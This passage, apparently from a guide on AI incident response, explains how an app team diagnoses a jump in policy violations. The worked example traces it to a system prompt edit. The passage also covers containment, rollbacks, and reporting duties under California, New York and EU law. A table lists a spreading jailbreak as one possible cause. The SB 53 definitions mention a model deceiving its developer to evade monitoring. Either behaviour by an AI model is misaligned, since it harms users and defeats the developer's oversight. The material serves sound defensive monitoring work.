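| Different mix of users | Both versions show a rise | No rise | A risky segment grows, but its rate stays level | Publicity, or a launch in a new market |
| Spreading jailbreak | Both versions show a rise | No rise | Similar requests raise one segment's rate | Someone shares the prompt |
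| New weights | Both versions show a rise | Rise | New version is worse on comparable requests | Model rollout |
| Edited system prompt | Both versions show a rise | Rise with the new prompt only | Rise follows the prompt hash | Prompt edit |
| Serving fault | Both versions show a rise | Rise only if requests reach faulty servers | One server pool or platform is worse | Routing, hardware or code change |
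| Broken output filter | Both versions show a rise | Rise | Blocks fall as violations rise | Filter change |

These patterns are typical but have important exceptions. An unchanged classifier may wrongly flag text in a new language, and the stored prompts may not include a new jailbreak, so the team still needs to read a sample of flags and send some of today's requests to the old snapshot.

Mixed causes produce intermediate results. Suppose a new classifier has a specificity of 99.85%, which adds 100 false alarms a day, and a new model adds enough violations for another 100 flags. Rescoring would give these rates:

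| Stored answers | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Day before the jump | 0.19% | 0.24% |
| Day of the jump | 0.24% | 0.29% |

The classifier and the conversations each account for half of the rise. A team that stopped after finding and repairing the classifier fault would still have a rate of 0.24%. A team should therefore check whether the causes it has found add up to the whole increase. If growth in role-play also contributed, the decomposition by segment could divide the conversations' half further.

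### The alert at 0.29%

For the story-writing app, the investigation might start with the raw logs, which confirm 580 flags in 200,000 conversations. The flags come from 470 accounts instead of the usual 285, so one person's script can't explain the rise. Next, both classifier versions flag 0.19% of conversations from the previous day and 0.29% from the day of the alert. Readers then judge 66 of 100 flagged conversations to be real violations, as expected if true violations had doubled.

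The team then reruns 1,000 borderline stored prompts with the current system prompt. The prompts produce 150 violations, up from 100. The increase is more than three standard deviations, and new users can't have caused it.

The logs record the same returned model version all day. But when the team splits the rate by hour, it finds a normal 0.19% before noon and 0.39% afterwards, which the dashboard had averaged together. The app normally has about 16 flags an hour, and after noon it has about 32. That is a rise of four standard deviations in a single hour, so the team can locate the onset fairly precisely.

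Two deployments happened that morning, a mobile app update at 9:00 and a system prompt edit at 11:50. The edit is the more likely cause because the violation rate stayed normal for three hours after the app update. The team reruns the 1,000 prompts with the old system prompt and gets 102 violations. It restores the old prompt, and the next day's rate is 0.19%.

The old prompt produced the usual number of violations when rerun through the same endpoint after noon. This also largely rules out a change by the provider as the cause, which the unchanged version string could not do.

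### When to contain the harm first

The team doesn't have to finish this work before it protects users. It can estimate the cost of waiting:

additional harm = additional violations per hour × hours until the cause is known × harm per violation

In the example above, the 220 or so additional violations all came in the 12 hours after noon, or about 18 an hour. At that rate, about 147 more explicit scenes would appear during an eight-hour investigation. For an app used only by adults, accepting those scenes may be better than hastily removing an update that fixed other problems. If the additional violations encouraged suicide or sexualised children, the team should disable the feature immediately.

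OpenAI and Anthropic have both acted before they fully understood a fault. OpenAI was still trying to understand the GPT-4o update after rolling it back, and Anthropic withdrew its new sampling code from Sonnet 4 without having reproduced the bug there.

Before containing the problem, the team should spend a few minutes saving evidence. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, warns that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten. The team should keep the logs, the exact system prompt, the classifier version, all settings and some requests that trigger the fault. A lab should also keep the suspect weights and serving software so it can test them away from users.

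A narrow fix preserves more evidence of the cause than a broad one. Blocking explicit scenes with an output filter, for example, leaves the model available for testing, while replacing the model, prompt and server software together may stop the violations but leave their cause unknown. An API customer can tighten its own filter, restore its own prompt or request another snapshot, but only the provider can restore the old weights behind a model name.

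### What a rollback proves

If the team restores one component and violations fall immediately, that component probably contributed to the rise. But the fall alone isn't proof, because a viral trend may have ended that day, restarting the servers may have cleared a fault, or the team may have changed something else at the same time.

A rollback can also undo a change that made a fault worse without fixing the fault. For example, reversing the load-balancing change that worsened Claude's routing fault in August 2025 would probably have reduced the complaints, but some requests would still have gone to the wrong servers.

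The team can get much better evidence by rolling back the component for a random half of users. Suppose the component raises the rate from 0.19% to 0.29% all day. The restored half should have about 190 flags in 100,000 conversations, and the other half about 290. This gap is about 4.6 standard deviations if conversations are independent, but less than two if flags cluster among heavy users as in the earlier example. With that clustering, the trial would need about three days. The trial also leaves half of the users on the suspect component, so it suits only mild violations. For serious ones, the team should roll back for everyone and compare the old and new components on stored prompts.

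A rollback that doesn't reduce violations is also useful evidence, but it doesn't always rule out the component that was rolled back. The restored model may continue scenes that the other version began, so the team should look first at conversations that started after the rollback. Restoring only the weights may also leave violations high if the fault comes from an instruction that affects both versions.

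### Whether the company has to report the rise

A rise in ordinary policy violations would not by itself trigger any of the main AI incident-reporting rules in California, New York or the European Union.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent | In force |
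| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
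| EU, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | In force |

The text of California's law appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a small company that builds a story-writing app on someone else's model has nothing to report. The model's developer must report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

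- death or bodily injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their theft or modification
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one of several listed ways
- death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

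A doubling in the number of explicit scenes fits none of these. Grok's antisemitic posts probably wouldn't have qualified either. Even a suicide after harmful chatbot advice might fall outside the definition, because giving bad advice is not obviously a loss of control.

New York's law uses the same four definitions (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026) and differs mainly in its deadline. Its 72-hour reporting period can begin when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). A developer may have to report a serious incident before it knows the technical cause.

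In the EU, "provider" means the company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The maker of a story-writing app could therefore be a provider, but Article 73 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), lists biometrics, employment and education among the high-risk fields. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the high-risk rules will apply to systems in these fields from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

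Even then, unexpected behaviour alone won't be reportable. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act requires reports only of incidents involving serious outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The draft interprets the last category as covering only significant, large-scale interference with rights.

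Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, serious harm to mental health counts as a serious incident and must be reported within 15 days. A rise in replies that reinforce delusions could therefore lead to a report if a user came to serious harm. The first report doesn't have to include the root cause, which the company adds later along with the inputs that contributed to the harmful output and any related near misses.

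So a team should look for severe outcomes as well as count violations. One conversation that contributed to a death may be reportable even if 220 additional love scenes are not. Some violations are illegal whether or not they count as incidents. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Cuatrecasas explains that a provider can break this rule if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A surge like Grok's could now be evidence of a breach.

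European law may also affect how a team investigates. Under *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider that has reported a serious incident must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the alterations to consider, so a rollback could qualify. The provider does not have to wait for permission, so the rule need not delay urgent containment for long.

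None of these reporting systems will help an outsider much with an unexplained jump. California and New York exempt individual incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028. California's disclosure rule for models is more relevant because it requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. But large developers set their own criteria for a substantial modification in their safety frameworks, so a small update such as the o4-mini snapshot could still go out without a public report.
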